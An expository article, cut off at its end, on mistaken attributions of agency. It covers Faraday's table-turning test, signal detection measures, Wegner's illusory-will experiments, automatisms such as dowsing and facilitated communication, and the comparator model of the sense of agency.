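# Errors in Attributing Agency: Feeling Control One Lacks and Seeing Intentions That Are Absent

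## What attributing agency means and how it can go wrong

Attributing agency means taking someone or something to be the source of an action. People attribute agency to themselves, to other people and animals, and often to things such as storms, cars and computer programs. They see agency where there is none, as when they feel they caused events in which they had no part or see purpose in accidents. They also overlook things that an agent did, including things they did themselves. The physicist Michael Faraday ran an early experiment on the subject in 1853, and some of the people it concerned were making both kinds of mistake at once.

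### Faraday's table

Spiritualism reached Europe from America in the winter of 1852–53, and its most popular practice was table-turning. Several people sat round a table with their hands on it and waited for it to move, which it often did, sometimes quite fast. At some séances, someone read out the alphabet and the table tilted at particular letters, spelling out a message. In a letter to *The Times* dated 28 June 1853, Faraday listed the public's many explanations: electricity, magnetism, attraction, the revolution of the earth, some unrecognised physical power, and "diabolical or supernatural agency".

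Faraday suspected that the sitters' own muscles were moving the table. To make sure nobody could object to the materials in his apparatus, he first tied plates of sandpaper, glass, clay, tinfoil, cardboard, wood and several other materials into a bundle and put it under a sitter's hand. The table moved as before. He then built an indicator to find out whether the table moved the hands or the hands moved the table. The sitter's hands lay on a piece of cardboard that could slide over the tabletop. A light lever pivoted on the table, with its short arm attached to a pin in the cardboard and its long arm serving as a pointer. If the table moved left before the hands did, it would carry the pivot with it and the pointer would swing left. If the hands pushed the cardboard left while the table stayed still, the pointer would swing right.

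The pointer wavered when Faraday hid it or the sitters looked away from it, although they believed they were pressing straight down. Even when the table stood still, their hands were "quite unwittingly" pushing it sideways in the direction they wanted it to go. Faraday thought this force built up during the long wait, as their fingers grew stiff and numb, until it was enough to move a table. When the sitters could see the pointer, it held steady and the table stopped turning, however much they wanted it to continue.

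He anticipated the objection that the cardboard moved first and dragged the table and the sitter along. He replied that the cardboard could be shrunk to a slip of paper weighing a few grains, or in principle to the skin of the fingertips. If the objection were right, a person holding out bare fingers in the air should then be drawn about the room.

In his letter, Faraday did not say how many sitters he tested, and he admitted that he had reached his conclusion before he started. But the lever could have proved him wrong, because a table that moved by itself would have sent the pointer the other way. Uncovering the lever also would not have stopped a magnetic force. A believer in spirits could perhaps reply that the spirit stopped because it was offended, but would still have to explain the sideways push.

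A sitter who credited a spirit with moving the table made two errors. The first was not noticing that they were moving it themselves. This is a false negative, or miss, which means failing to attribute agency that is present. The second was taking a spirit to be at work. This is a false positive, or false alarm, which means attributing agency where there is none. One error can occur without the other. A sitter who blamed electricity, for example, made only the first. Faraday's experiment did not test whether the miss led to the false alarm, though it may have, since a table that moves when nobody seems to be pushing it seems to need another mover.

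### What makes something an agent

Some philosophers define agency more strictly than others. In the minimal sense, an agent is anything whose behaviour is directed at a goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Agency* describes one version, from Barandiaran and colleagues (2009), in which an agent is a unified thing, distinct from its surroundings, that does something by itself in accord with a goal or norm. Bacteria qualify because they regulate their exchanges with the environment in a way that keeps them alive. The account doesn't require them to represent their goal.

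In the fuller sense, an agent acts on intentions. The standard theory, which owes most to the philosopher Donald Davidson, is roughly that an event is an intentional action when mental states such as beliefs, desires and intentions cause it in the right way. The theory needs the qualification "in the right way" because of cases like Davidson's climber, who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on the rope and is so unnerved by the thought that his grip loosens. His desire caused him to let go, but he did not let go on purpose.

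Davidson and Elizabeth Anscombe both held that a single event can be intentional under one description and unintentional under another. Someone who turns on a light and thereby alerts a burglar does both, but means to do only the first. On that view, moving the table was something Faraday's sitters did, because they meant to press on it and moved it by pressing at a slant. Anyone who thinks the slant was a twitch, and not part of the pressing, will say that they caused the movement without acting. Faraday hedged, calling it a "quasi involuntary muscular action" because in many sitters the effect followed their wishes.

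Neither definition mentions consciousness. Defenders of the standard theory do not require an agent to go through its reasons consciously, and people do drive cars and hold conversations without doing so. One can count a bacterium as an agent without supposing that it feels anything. Conversely, if a machine pushes down a person's finger, the person is conscious of the movement but is not acting. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, treats intentional, elementary and conscious agency separately, partly because it is hard to describe simpler forms in positive terms in an account that begins with human intentional action.

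### Feeling, judging, detecting and reading intentions

Errors about agency also differ in what the person is wrong about. The sense of agency is the feeling that one is causing an action or its effects. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes this feeling from the facts of agency (who actually did what) and the judgement of agency (a person's explicit belief about who did it). Usually all three agree. Someone who opens a window feels that they are opening it and would say so if asked. But a gambler can feel that a hard throw produced a six while knowing that it did not. Other people can also make the judgement of agency, as when a court finds a defendant guilty who reports no feeling of having done the deed.

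Agency detection is directed outwards. Kühnen and Kitayama (2020) define it as the ability to identify intentional actors in the environment, and add that people readily go on to assign such actors beliefs, feelings and intentions. Assigning a particular intention is a further step that can fail in its own ways. A walker who hears a twig snap and thinks "somebody is there" has detected an agent. A walker who thinks "somebody is following me" has also attributed an intention, and may be wrong about it even if somebody is there. At the séance, "a spirit is present" and "the spirit wants to give us a name" were likewise separate claims, and the second needed more evidence.

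### How an experiment can show that an attribution is wrong

Calling any of these attributions mistaken requires knowing the truth from a source other than what the person feels or says. Faraday used a lever to discover it. An experimenter can also set the true cause in advance and then find out what people think it is.

In *The apparent action causation*, Pailhès and Kuhn (2020) used an old conjuring trick in which a spectator cuts a pack of cards wherever they like. The experimenter lays one pile crosswise on the other, asks the spectator's name as a distraction, then lifts the upper pile and points to "their" card. Depending on which pile goes on top, this is either the card at the cut or the card that was originally on top of the pack. Of the 30 people who received the predetermined card, two realised the experimenter had forced it on them. Before looking at the card, all 60 participants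 rated their control over it from 0 to 100. The average was 46.8, and participants whose cut made no difference rated their control about as high as those whose cut decided the card.

The evidence for no difference is only moderate (the data were about 3.8 times more likely if there was none), and with groups of 30, a difference of nearly half a standard deviation in either direction remains possible. A rating of 46.8 is also modest, and even the participants whose cut counted could not see which card they were cutting to. Still, the experiment shows that participants' feeling of control was a poor guide to whether they had any.

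The same method works for bodily movement. In *Modulating the sense of agency with external cues*, Moore, Wegner and Haggard (2009) strapped each participant's index finger to a key. In some blocks of trials the participant pressed the key at will. In others a hidden motor, or an experimenter pulling a cord, drew the finger down. Before the movement, participants heard a tone that either matched or did not match the tone that would follow it. They then estimated the gap between the movement and the second tone. People tend to judge this gap shorter when they have acted voluntarily, so researchers take a short estimate as an indirect sign of the sense of agency. The idea for the first tone came from the theory of apparent mental causation, which holds that people feel they willed an event when a fitting thought comes just before it.

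Among the 25 participants in the analysis, a matching tone shortened the estimates, and it shortened them more when somebody or something else had moved the participant's finger. Participants had not chosen to make those key presses, so any sense of agency the tone added was false. But a shorter estimate in milliseconds doesn't show that a participant thought they had pressed the key.

Both experiments depend on agreement about what would make the attribution true. Everyone agrees that the cut controls the card if a different cut would have produced a different card. There is no such agreement about what would make a bacterium or a language model an agent, and people might still disagree even if they had a complete description of how it works.

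On the philosopher Daniel Dennett's instrumentalist view, it is right to ascribe beliefs and goals to a system when doing so successfully predicts its behaviour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this view poses no obvious obstacle to treating AI systems as intentional agents. Realists require an agent to have internal states that really represent the world, and it is far from obvious whether AI systems have them. The minimal account from Barandiaran and colleagues excludes current machines because it requires an agent to maintain itself by metabolism, which even bacteria do.

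Writers on AI also disagree about what agency requires. According to *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025), AI researchers generally set much looser conditions for agency than people apply to humans. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) criticises accounts based on outward performance because they let a system pass as an agent even if its internal processes are nothing like those of genuine agency. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) argues that today's AI systems have no agency in any meaningful sense because their purposes come from outside and any randomness in their output is itself a design decision. This argument assumes that an agent's goals must originate within it. The standard theory, as stated above, does not require this, since it concerns whether mental states cause the behaviour, regardless of where those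 states come from.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues, more radically, that any verdict on whether a system is an agent depends on four arbitrary choices: where the system's boundary lies, which causal variables to use in deciding whether it causes its own actions, what counts as pursuing a goal, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. Calling the choices arbitrary may be too strong, since some could turn out to be far more useful than others for prediction. Either way, an experimenter can call an attribution of agency plainly false when every serious account agrees that it is, as with the attribution of agency to a table. In other cases, an experiment can show only that the attribution is false by a stated criterion, and someone who holds a different criterion may fairly call the same answer correct.

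### What a count of errors reveals about the observer

Even when the truth is known, an observer who makes many mistakes is not necessarily bad at telling agents from non-agents. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions based on uncertain evidence, explains why.

Each case gives the observer an impression of some strength, such as how much a rustle in the bushes sounds like a person. Agents produce stronger impressions on average than other causes do, but the two ranges overlap because some people move quietly and some gusts of wind are loud. The observer answers "yes" whenever the impression passes a threshold, which the theory calls the criterion. Errors depend both on how far apart the two ranges lie (sensitivity) and on where the observer puts the criterion (response bias). An observer who lowers the criterion detects more agents and raises more false alarms, but is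 no better or worse at telling agents from other causes.

Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas. Let H be the hit rate, the share of real agents that the observer detects, and F the false-alarm rate, the share of agentless cases in which the observer reports an agent. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. Then:

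d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

A d′ of zero means that the observer cannot tell the cases apart at all, and higher values mean better discrimination. A negative c means a leaning towards "yes" and a positive c a leaning towards "no". (Some authors leave out the minus sign, which reverses the meaning.)

A hypothetical observer, A, detects 90% of agents and raises false alarms in 40% of cases without one. Since z(0.90) is about 1.28 and z(0.40) is about −0.25, A's sensitivity (d′) is about 1.53 and A's criterion (c) is about −0.51. Observer B is more cautious, detecting 60% of agents with 10% false alarms. Observer C detects 50% with 40% false alarms.

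| Observer | Agents detected | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 40% | 1.53 | −0.51 |
| B | 60% | 10% | 1.53 | +0.51 |
| C | 50% | 40% | 0.25 | +0.13 |

A high false-alarm rate does not by itself show poor discrimination. A and B are equally good at telling agents from non-agents, although A raises four times as many false alarms and so looks much more gullible. B is more cautious and misses four agents in ten, while A misses one in ten. A may even have the better policy if missing an agent is worse than raising a false alarm. C has the same false-alarm rate as A but can barely tell agents from non-agents.

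An experiment that presents only agentless cases cannot distinguish A from C, because it yields no hit rate. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, in its entry on signal detection, calls testing only one kind of case a surprisingly common mistake. As Stanislaw and Todorov explain, d′ is independent of bias only if both ranges of impressions follow normal curves with the same spread, and a single pair of rates cannot test whether they do. Researchers can collect confidence ratings to check the equal-spread assumption, or they can show an agent and a non-agent together and ask which is which, so that the observer needs no criterion.

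Whether errors come from bias or from poor sensitivity also affects which remedy would help. Factory inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a shift wears on, and Stanislaw and Todorov report that this is usually due to a change in bias, so remedies for failing sensitivity would not work. Telling observer A to be more careful would reduce false alarms but increase missed agents. It would do little for C, who needs better evidence.

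## Mistakes about which actions are one's own

People judging whether they caused an event have evidence that an outside observer lacks, because they know what they were thinking just before it happened. *Apparent Mental Causation* (Wegner and Wheatley, 1999) proposed that the feeling of willing an act comes from this evidence. On this theory, people notice a thought and then an action, and infer that the thought caused the action rather than perceiving the causation directly. Because this inference can be wrong, people may believe they caused events that only happened to fit their thoughts, and they may fail to recognise their own acts when the fit is poor.

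### Priority, consistency and exclusivity

Wegner and Wheatley ask readers to imagine looking at a tree in a park on a windless day. The reader thinks a particular limb is about to move, and it does. A little later the same thing happens again. By then, most people would distinctly feel that they were somehow moving the limb.

Wegner and Wheatley imagine a person who thinks of a tree branch moving just before it moves, and so feels that they moved it. The feeling depends on three conditions, which they call priority, consistency and exclusivity. The thought must come shortly before the event, because a thought that comes afterwards is only a perception or memory of the movement. The thought must also fit the event, so the feeling is lost if something else happens instead. Finally, no other cause can be apparent, such as a lumberjack moving the branch. Wegner and Wheatley think the same process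 makes people feel that they control their own arms and legs. People get ideas of what their limbs will do, the limbs do it, and they feel that they willed it.

The conditions come from research on how people perceive physical causes. When one object touches another and the second moves immediately, the first seems to have launched it. If there is a short delay, the second object seems to have moved by itself. Wegner and Wheatley could only guess how long before an act a thought can occur and still seem to cause it. People tend to see an ambiguous figure, such as a line drawing of a cube, switch appearance after about three seconds, so perhaps a thought stays linked to an act for that long. A longer estimate comes from short-term memory, which can hold an item without rehearsal for up to about 30 seconds.

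Oddly, planning an act well in advance should therefore add little to the feeling of having willed it, unless the plan comes back to mind at the time. In Wegner and Wheatley's example, a woman thinks of emptying a bowl of soup over her boss's head, forgets the idea, and does it some days later at a quiet dinner party. They expect she would not feel she had willed it.

Rival causes can include a person's own habits as well as other people. Someone who foresees eating a whole bag of potato chips, and then eats it, may feel little will in doing so if they know they eat chips compulsively. But resisting the chips may bring a strong feeling of will, because the thought seems to have overcome the habit.

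Under the theory, a person who infers that their thought caused an action may be right. But Wegner and Wheatley point out that an unconscious process might produce both the thought and the action, just as low air pressure moves a barometer's needle and brings a storm. The person would feel the same whether the thought had helped cause the action or had only come before it.

### The I Spy experiment

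If the theory is right, an experimenter should be able to make people feel they willed another person's action by prompting a fitting thought at the right moment. Wegner and Wheatley based their test on the Ouija board, a lettered board on which several people slide a pointer together, supposedly guided by spirits.

The participants were 51 undergraduates at the University of Virginia. Each sat across a table from a confederate posing as another participant. Both put their fingertips on a 12-centimetre square board mounted on a computer mouse and moved it in slow circles, which moved the cursor over a picture of about 50 small toys from the children's book *I Spy*. The experimenter asked them to stop about every 30 seconds and to rate each stop by marking a line that ran from "I allowed the stop to happen" to "I intended to make the stop". The experimenters converted the marks to percentages.

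The participant wore headphones and heard music that signalled when to stop, along with a single word on each trial, such as "swan". The participant believed the partner, a confederate, was hearing different words, but the confederate was hearing instructions. On four trials, the instructions told the confederate to steer to a particular toy and stop there. The participant heard the toy's name 30 seconds, 5 seconds or 1 second before the stop, or 1 second after it. On the remaining trials, the confederate let the participant make the stop.

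Participants rated the forced stops as 52% intended on average and the unforced ones as 56%. Ratings of the forced stops were higher when the word came 1 or 5 seconds before the stop than when it came 30 seconds before or 1 second after. The philosopher Eddy Nahmias (2005), in *Agency, authorship, and illusion*, says they rose from roughly 45% to 60%.

The priority condition predicts this pattern, but the data behind it are limited. The confederate often could not force the stop, for instance because the cursor was too far from the toy, and Wegner and Wheatley discarded those trials. That left between 27 and 40 valid responses at each time point, and only eight participants had valid responses at all four. They therefore used a statistical model that assumes the gaps in the data are random. The evidence for the rise and fall is a single quadratic effect (F(1, 47) = 5.00, p ≈ 0.03).

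The gaps may not have been random. If forcing a stop was easiest when the participant was already heading for the toy, the remaining trials would include more stops that the participant had helped to make. Wegner and Wheatley checked for this in the unforced trials, where participants stopped on average 7.60 centimetres from a toy they had just heard named and 7.83 centimetres from it when the word referred to nothing on the screen. The difference was not significant, so hearing a toy named did not by itself lead participants to stop closer to it. They might still have helped move the cursor once the confederate had started towards a toy they were looking for. In interviews afterwards, many said they had searched the screen for the things they heard named.

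The rating scale is also a problem. Its low end was "I allowed the stop to happen", so a participant who thought the partner had made the stop had no clear way to record that. A mark near the middle could mean a weak sense of having intended the stop or uncertainty about who had made it.

A direct replication with complete data would settle some of this, but *Against the Illusory Will Hypothesis*, Reimer's 2020 critique of the experiment, cites none. Wegner's later work used other tasks. In one, participants tried to stop a square moving on a computer screen, though the computer could also have stopped it. They judged themselves more responsible for the stop if the experimenters had primed them with the position where the square stopped. That supports the general idea, but it doesn't repeat the comparison of four time points.

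### Other people's arms and other people's luck

Participants in the I Spy experiment had some control, since they had a hand on the mouse. Wegner, Sparrow and Winerman (*Vicarious Agency*, 2004) looked for the same effect in participants who had no control over the movements. Each participant stood in front of a mirror in a smock, with their arms hidden underneath. A helper hidden behind them reached gloved hands through the sleeves, to where the participant's own hands would be. The helper followed 26 recorded instructions, such as waving hello or giving the OK sign. Sixteen participants heard the instructions over headphones and 17 heard nothing. Those who heard the instructions reported more control over the arms, but there was no significant difference in whether the arms felt like their own.

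In a second experiment, with 137 participants, people who heard instructions that did not match the movements reported no more control than people who heard nothing, so the effect depended on the match. The helper also snapped a rubber band against one of their own wrists before and after the movements, while researchers measured the participant's skin conductance, which rises with arousal. Everyone reacted to the first snap, but only the group with matching instructions reacted as strongly to the second. Wegner and colleagues suggest that this group had come to feel some empathy with the arms. Skin conductance is a useful measure because people can't easily change it to please an experimenter, but it was almost unrelated to how much control each participant reported (a correlation of 0.05).

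The third experiment, with 123 participants, varied the timing. Instructions that came three seconds late led to an average rating of 1.71 on a scale from 1 to 7, about the same as silence (1.82). Instructions three seconds early led to 2.55. Some participants made small matching movements under the smock and gave the highest ratings, averaging 2.87. Others tapped their legs instead and still averaged 2.32, so the feeling did not depend on secretly copying the helper. Participants who heard each instruction at the same time as the helper and did nothing else averaged only 2.02, although the same condition had worked in the first two experiments. With 21 people in each group, a gap of 0.2 points from silence could easily be chance. The difference between hearing and not hearing the instructions in time is clear only when all four groups with timely instructions are combined.

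*Everyday Magical Powers* (Pronin, Wegner and colleagues, 2006) examined whether people feel responsible for events that their own movements could not have caused. The experimenters told participants that the study was about voodoo as a source of physical symptoms and had them stick pins in a doll that bore another person's name. This "victim", a confederate, then reported a slight headache. For some participants, the confederate had been obnoxious beforehand, arriving late, littering and wearing a T-shirt that read "Stupid people shouldn't breed". Those participants had more hostile thoughts about the victim and felt more responsible for the headache. In a follow-up, the experimenters instructed people to think either malevolent or neutral thoughts about an inoffensive victim. The malevolent group again felt more responsible, and this time also felt guiltier.

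In a more benign version of the experiment, a confederate in a semitransparent blindfold threw a toy basketball at a hoop and usually scored. Before each throw, a spectator pictured either the ball going in or the shooter lifting a dumbbell. Spectators who had pictured successful shots took more credit for the score than those who had pictured the dumbbell. The researchers then asked 67 spectators at a real basketball game at Princeton to think either about how each home player could contribute to the team's play or about how to recognise each player in a crowd. More than half an hour later, those who had thought about the players' contributions felt more responsible for how the team was doing.

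| Experiment | Rating scale | Fitting thought | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person's arms, first experiment (Wegner and colleagues) | 1–7 | 3.00 | 2.05 |
| Another person's arms, second experiment (Wegner and colleagues) | 1–7 | 2.46 | 1.74 |
| Voodoo doll, obnoxious victim (Pronin and colleagues) | 1–9 | 3.94 | 2.02 |
| Voodoo doll, instructed thoughts (Pronin and colleagues) | 1–9 | 3.94 | 2.76 |
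| Basketball shots (Pronin and colleagues) | 1–7 | 2.38 | 1.63 |
| College game (Pronin and colleagues) | 1–6 | 2.24 | 1.57 |

Every average is below the midpoint of its scale. Having a thought that matched the event led people from denying nearly all influence to allowing that they might have had a little. Few of them can have believed outright that they had moved another person's arms or won a basketball game.

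Some of the averages for magical influence also combine felt causation with effort, because they include a question about how much participants had *tried* to affect the outcome. A participant who detests the victim may well try harder when pushing in the pins and report that accurately. In the follow-up, Pronin and colleagues also excluded eight people who had not had the thoughts the instructions called for. This made it more likely that each group had the intended thoughts, but it weakened random assignment's protection against other differences between the groups, since people who can think evil thoughts on request may differ from those who can't.

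Pronin and colleagues asked 58 people who had watched the Super Bowl on television how much they had thought about the game and how responsible they felt for its outcome. Those who had thought about it more tended to feel more responsible (a correlation of 0.40). The link was about as strong among the 39 fans of the losing team, which is evidence against the idea that people were just taking credit for a result they liked. But the researchers did not control what the viewers thought, and devoted fans may both think more about a game and feel more involved in it.

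In the basketball experiment, each spectator had a witness, a second participant who read the visualisation instructions but did not have to carry them out. Witnesses credited the spectator with influence in the same way as spectators credited themselves, although witnesses had no access to any inner feeling of effort. These questionnaires therefore at least partly measure a judgement that anyone can make from the same facts, rather than a feeling that only the person acting has.

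### Control without a matching thought

In the Criss-Cross force, a card trick, a spectator's cut has no effect on the card they receive. The trick works without prompting participants to think of a particular card beforehand. They cut the deck themselves and firmly expect the cut to affect which card they get.

Magicians explain the trick differently. Pailhès and Kuhn surveyed 91 of them, who rated the pause between the cut and the choice, and the distraction during that pause, as the most important factors. In an experiment with 90 people, Pailhès and Kuhn removed the distraction for one group, and both the distraction and the pause for another. Neither change made a difference. Only four of the 90 realised that their cut had not mattered, and they were spread over all three groups.

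Pailhès and Kuhn next tried to expose the trick by numbering the back of every card, so that anyone could see the original top card coming back. Only 5 of 30 people noticed, compared with 14 of 30 when the experimenter skipped crossing the piles and handed over the top card after the cut. When asked to re-enact what had happened, most participants got the sequence wrong, and many remembered taking the card they had cut to. Pailhès and Kuhn conclude that people replace an unfamiliar procedure with the familiar one it resembles. On this account, people misjudge their control because they are mistaken about what happened. Participants who understood the trick rated their control lower, as one would expect if the feeling of control depends partly on what people believe happened.

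Their ratings still need careful interpretation, because participants often explained a low score by saying that the experimenter had told them which card to take or that they could not see its face. These are sensible reasons for feeling little control, but they have nothing to do with whether the cut mattered.

### Disowning one's own act

Faraday's table-turners made the opposite mistake when they pushed a table without feeling that they did. Psychologists call this an automatism, an act that looks voluntary but doesn't feel willed. Wegner and Wheatley explain several automatisms as cases where one of their conditions for feeling that one willed an act isn't met.

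Dowsers search for underground water with a forked stick and often report that the stick moves by itself. Evon Vogt and Ray Hyman described the mechanics in a classic 1959 study. A dowser holding a Y-shaped rod in both palms moves the wrists slightly together or apart, and the pressure can make the point swing up or down quickly. The rod's movement is so hard to predict from the wrist movements that dowsers lose track of the connection. They look back for a thought that matches what the rod did and find none, so consistency fails. They then credit a force that supposedly knows where the water is.

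A weight hanging on a chain from someone's hand, known as a Chevreul pendulum, behaves similarly. Users have taken its swings for messages from the occult or from their own unconscious. Moving the hand one way sends the weight the other way, and a badly timed attempt to stop it can set it going again. The weight typically moves as the holder expects, especially when the holder is trying to prevent that movement. This last finding shows that what the person has in mind affects the pendulum even while the person feels no control over it.

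The Ouija board adds another source of confusion because other people also have their fingers on the pointer. Each player can attribute the movement to somebody else, or to a spirit if everybody denies pushing, so exclusivity fails. Wegner and Wheatley suggest that something similar happens in hypnosis. The hypnotist gives a long series of easy instructions, and the person thinks of each act and does it. After enough repetitions, the person's own thoughts come to seem like echoes of the hypnotist's words. Wegner and Wheatley do not test this possible explanation.

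Action projection is doing something oneself and believing that somebody else did it. One experiment studied this in a setting where the true actor was known. Wegner and Valerie Fuller called it "clever hands", after Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to unwitting cues from its questioners. Participants rested their fingers on a "yes" key and a "no" key, with a confederate's fingers on top of theirs. The experimenter asked participants to sense the confederate's unconscious muscle movements and press the keys on the confederate's behalf. Participants then heard easy questions, such as whether Washington, DC, is the capital of the United States, and believed that the confederate heard them too.

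The confederate heard no questions, yet participants answered 87% of them correctly, so the knowledge was their own. They still credited the confederate with 37% of the influence on the answers. Wegner and Wheatley suggest, based on six experiments, that participants produced the answers automatically and missed their own part because they had been led to expect another cause. In signal detection terms, participants made a miss about their own agency and a false alarm about the confederate's.

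### Facilitated communication

The same confusion has done harm outside the laboratory. In facilitated communication, a helper, the facilitator, holds or steadies the hand of a person with a communication disorder, who appears to type on a keyboard. The method sometimes produced fluent prose from people who had never spoken. Facilitators were usually sincere and had a strong sense that they were only helping.

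Watching facilitated typing can't show who is choosing the words, because both people's hands are moving. In a typical controlled trial of the 1990s, experimenters showed the disabled person one picture and the facilitator another, without letting either see the other's, and asked the disabled person to type what their picture was. The typed word named the facilitator's picture, which indicates that the facilitator was the author. When both saw the same picture, the answers were correct, which explains why the method looked so convincing in everyday use. Summarising the research in 1999, Wegner and Wheatley write that the content was "fully traceable to the facilitator".

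Facilitators can easily mistake their own typing for the other person's, because they are trained to see that person as the author and that person's hand is on the keys. Each small push the facilitator makes feels like a response to the other person's movement. The facilitator's confidence is therefore not evidence that the method works, since a facilitator who was writing every word could feel just as sure.

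Newer methods, such as the Rapid Prompting Method and Spelling to Communicate, generally avoid holding the person's hand. Instead, the assistant often holds up a board of letters and the person points. This removes the most obvious way to influence the answer, but an assistant who knows the expected answer can still steer the pointing by moving the board or by prompting. In 2018 the American Speech-Language-Hearing Association, the professional body for speech therapists in the United States, advised against the Rapid Prompting Method because users come to depend on prompts and the method lacks scientific validity. It said that facilitated communication should not be used at all. Any of these methods can be tested by giving the assistant and the disabled person different information, since an assistant who doesn't know the answer can't supply it. Failing such a test would mean that the spelled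 messages don't reveal what the person has to say, not that the person has nothing to say. People who rely on the messages may overlook the person's real attempts to communicate.

### From a fallible feeling to an illusion

Wegner concluded from these cases that "believing that our conscious thoughts cause our actions is an error", as the 1999 paper puts it, and he titled his 2002 book *The Illusion of Conscious Will*. The evidence shows that people can feel responsible for actions they didn't perform and can lack that feeling for actions they did perform. Showing that thoughts don't cause actions in ordinary cases requires a further argument.

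Wegner suggested that automatisms reveal how all action comes about, with the feeling of will added on top. Nahmias (2002), in *When consciousness matters*, objects that these exceptions cannot establish the rule. A car can roll downhill with its engine off, but that does not show that the engine does nothing when it is running. Similarly, people may sometimes act without a conscious intention, but when they do have one, it may still help cause the action. The cases Wegner collected are consistent with both his view and Nahmias's reply that automatisms may differ from ordinary action precisely because conscious intention is missing.

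They also leave out most of what people mean by acting on an intention. Wegner concentrated on thoughts that occur a few seconds before a movement. But someone who decides in the morning to drive to a friend's house and apologise has formed an intention that organises the whole trip, although few of the movements at the wheel follow a conscious thought. Nahmias argues that conscious thought has much of its effect at this earlier stage, when people deliberate and plan. Even the pendulum example gives his view some support, since trying to hold the pendulum still would not make it swing if conscious aims had no effect on behaviour.

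Wegner might have agreed. Marvan (2021), in *Was Wegner rejecting mental causality?*, argues that Wegner's critics misread him. On this interpretation, Wegner held only that the feeling of will is an unreliable guide to what caused an act. Marvan quotes Wegner's 2004 reply to the question of whether thought can still cause action if the feeling is not authentic: "Of course it can." Marvan blames much of the confusion on a diagram in which unconscious causes lead separately to the thought and to the action, with only an "apparent" path between the two.

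That interpretation makes Wegner more consistent than his texts are. The sentence about the error of believing in our thoughts is hard to read as a remark about reliability alone. But the same paper also says that the real and apparent causes of action probably correspond some of the time, and that the feeling of will can indicate, though not conclusively, that the mind is causing an act. The experiments support this weaker claim. They cannot show how often the feeling is wrong in daily life, because the experimenters created situations in which the usual cues did not match the true cause.

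Marvan also describes Wegner's proposal for testing whether a thought contributes to an act. The researcher treats the thought as a variable, comparing what people do when they have the intention with what they do when they lack it, and ignores what they feel. Marvan cites a 2013 experiment in which Volker Zschorlich and Rüdiger Köhling applied magnetic stimulation to the brain and examined the effect of consciously intending a particular wrist movement. Marvan reads the results as favouring a strong causal role for the intention.

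Reimer argues that participants in the I Spy experiment may have misjudged what their hands had done, whereas Wegner and Wheatley assumed that they were mistaken about the power of their thoughts. Participants and confederates were pushing the same board, each adjusting to the other, which makes it hard to tell how much one's own push contributes. Participants may have taken the question about intention to be about this contribution. If so, they never experienced a thought as causing a movement. Reimer points to the similar ratings for forced and unforced stops, 52% and 56%, as a sign that both people contributed throughout. He also reports the philosopher Sven Walter's objection that fully intended stops should have scored close to 100.

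This plausibly explains the middling ratings. It explains less well why the ratings rose when the word came just before the stop, since participants had no obvious reason to push harder on those trials. Reimer could answer that a well-timed word made them overestimate their push. But then the timing of a thought would affect what people think they did, which is a large part of what Wegner and Wheatley claimed, even if nobody experiences the thought as a cause. The explanation also doesn't apply to the borrowed arms in the mirror, where participants were not sharing a movement with anyone.

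Nahmias doubts that the three conditions are enough to produce the ordinary feeling of acting. The neurologist Oliver Sacks described a patient, Christina, who had lost proprioception, the sense of where one's body is and how it is moving, and who learned to get about by watching her limbs. Her intentions came before her movements and matched them, and she knew of no other cause, yet she said it was as if something had been scooped out of her "right at the centre". The conditions don't seem to be necessary either, because musicians and athletes feel that a well-practised performance is theirs without thinking of each movement beforehand.

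Nahmias suspects that the missing signals from the body also explain why people in front of the mirror reported so little control. He imagines a stricter version of the experiment, in which the experimenter would numb participants' arms, let them see that they could still move their arms, and then secretly restrain those arms while a confederate's arms carried out the commands. Nahmias predicts that participants would say they had moved their own arms, reasoning that nobody else could have done it, but would still lack the full feeling of having moved them.

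## How the brain works out who acted

Nahmias's imagined experiment depends on the signals people get from moving their own bodies. Those signals are central to the comparator model, the traditional account of the sense of agency in movement research. The model begins with the commands the brain sends to the muscles, whereas Wegner and Wheatley began with a person's thoughts.

### Prediction and comparison

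When someone reaches for a cup, the brain sends a motor command to the arm. A copy of the command, called the efference copy, goes to a forward model, a system that predicts how the movement will feel and look. The real sensations arrive slightly later, and the brain compares them with the prediction. If they match, the person experiences the movement as their own; otherwise, the sensation seems to come from something else.

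The model explains why people can barely tickle themselves. They predict the touch of their own fingers, and this weakens the sensation. The model also offers an explanation for delusions of control, in which people with schizophrenia feel that someone or something else is moving their body. Sarah-Jayne Blakemore and colleagues, whose work Moore and colleagues summarise, traced these delusions to a faulty forward model. A patient decides to lift an arm and lifts it, but without an accurate prediction the movement doesn't feel like the patient's own.

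Chris Frith and John Done looked for such a fault in *Experiences of alien control in schizophrenia reflect a disorder in the central monitoring of action* (1989). They gave psychiatric patients a joystick game in which players often moved the wrong way. When the screen hid the result of a move, players could notice a mistake quickly only by keeping track of the command they had just given their hand. Patients who reported alien control corrected fewer of these mistakes than other patients did, but they did well when they could see the result. This fits a problem with monitoring one's own commands, but it doesn't explain why patients blame another agent. A failed match could just as well leave someone thinking that their arm had twitched.

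Healthy people also know little about the movements they control. In *Limited conscious monitoring of motor performance in normal subjects* (1998), Pierre Fourneret and Marc Jeannerod asked people to draw a line straight ahead with a hidden hand while they watched the line appear on a screen. A computer tilted the visible line by up to 10 degrees, so participants had to veer the other way to keep the line straight. They did this easily, but when the experimenters asked which way their hand had gone, they tended to say it had gone roughly straight. Their motor systems must have registered the mismatch, because their hands corrected for it, yet they didn't notice the correction. A mismatch therefore does not automatically make people feel that something else is in control.

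Some people with paralysis on one side of the body have the opposite problem. They intend to move the paralysed limb and feel that they have moved it, although it lies still. No sensation matches their prediction, so on the comparator model they should not feel that they acted. The model is also hard to reconcile with the finger-pulling experiment by Moore and colleagues. When a motor pulled a participant's finger down, there was no motor command and so no prediction to compare, but a matching tone beforehand still changed the participant's time estimates.

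### Weighing unreliable cues

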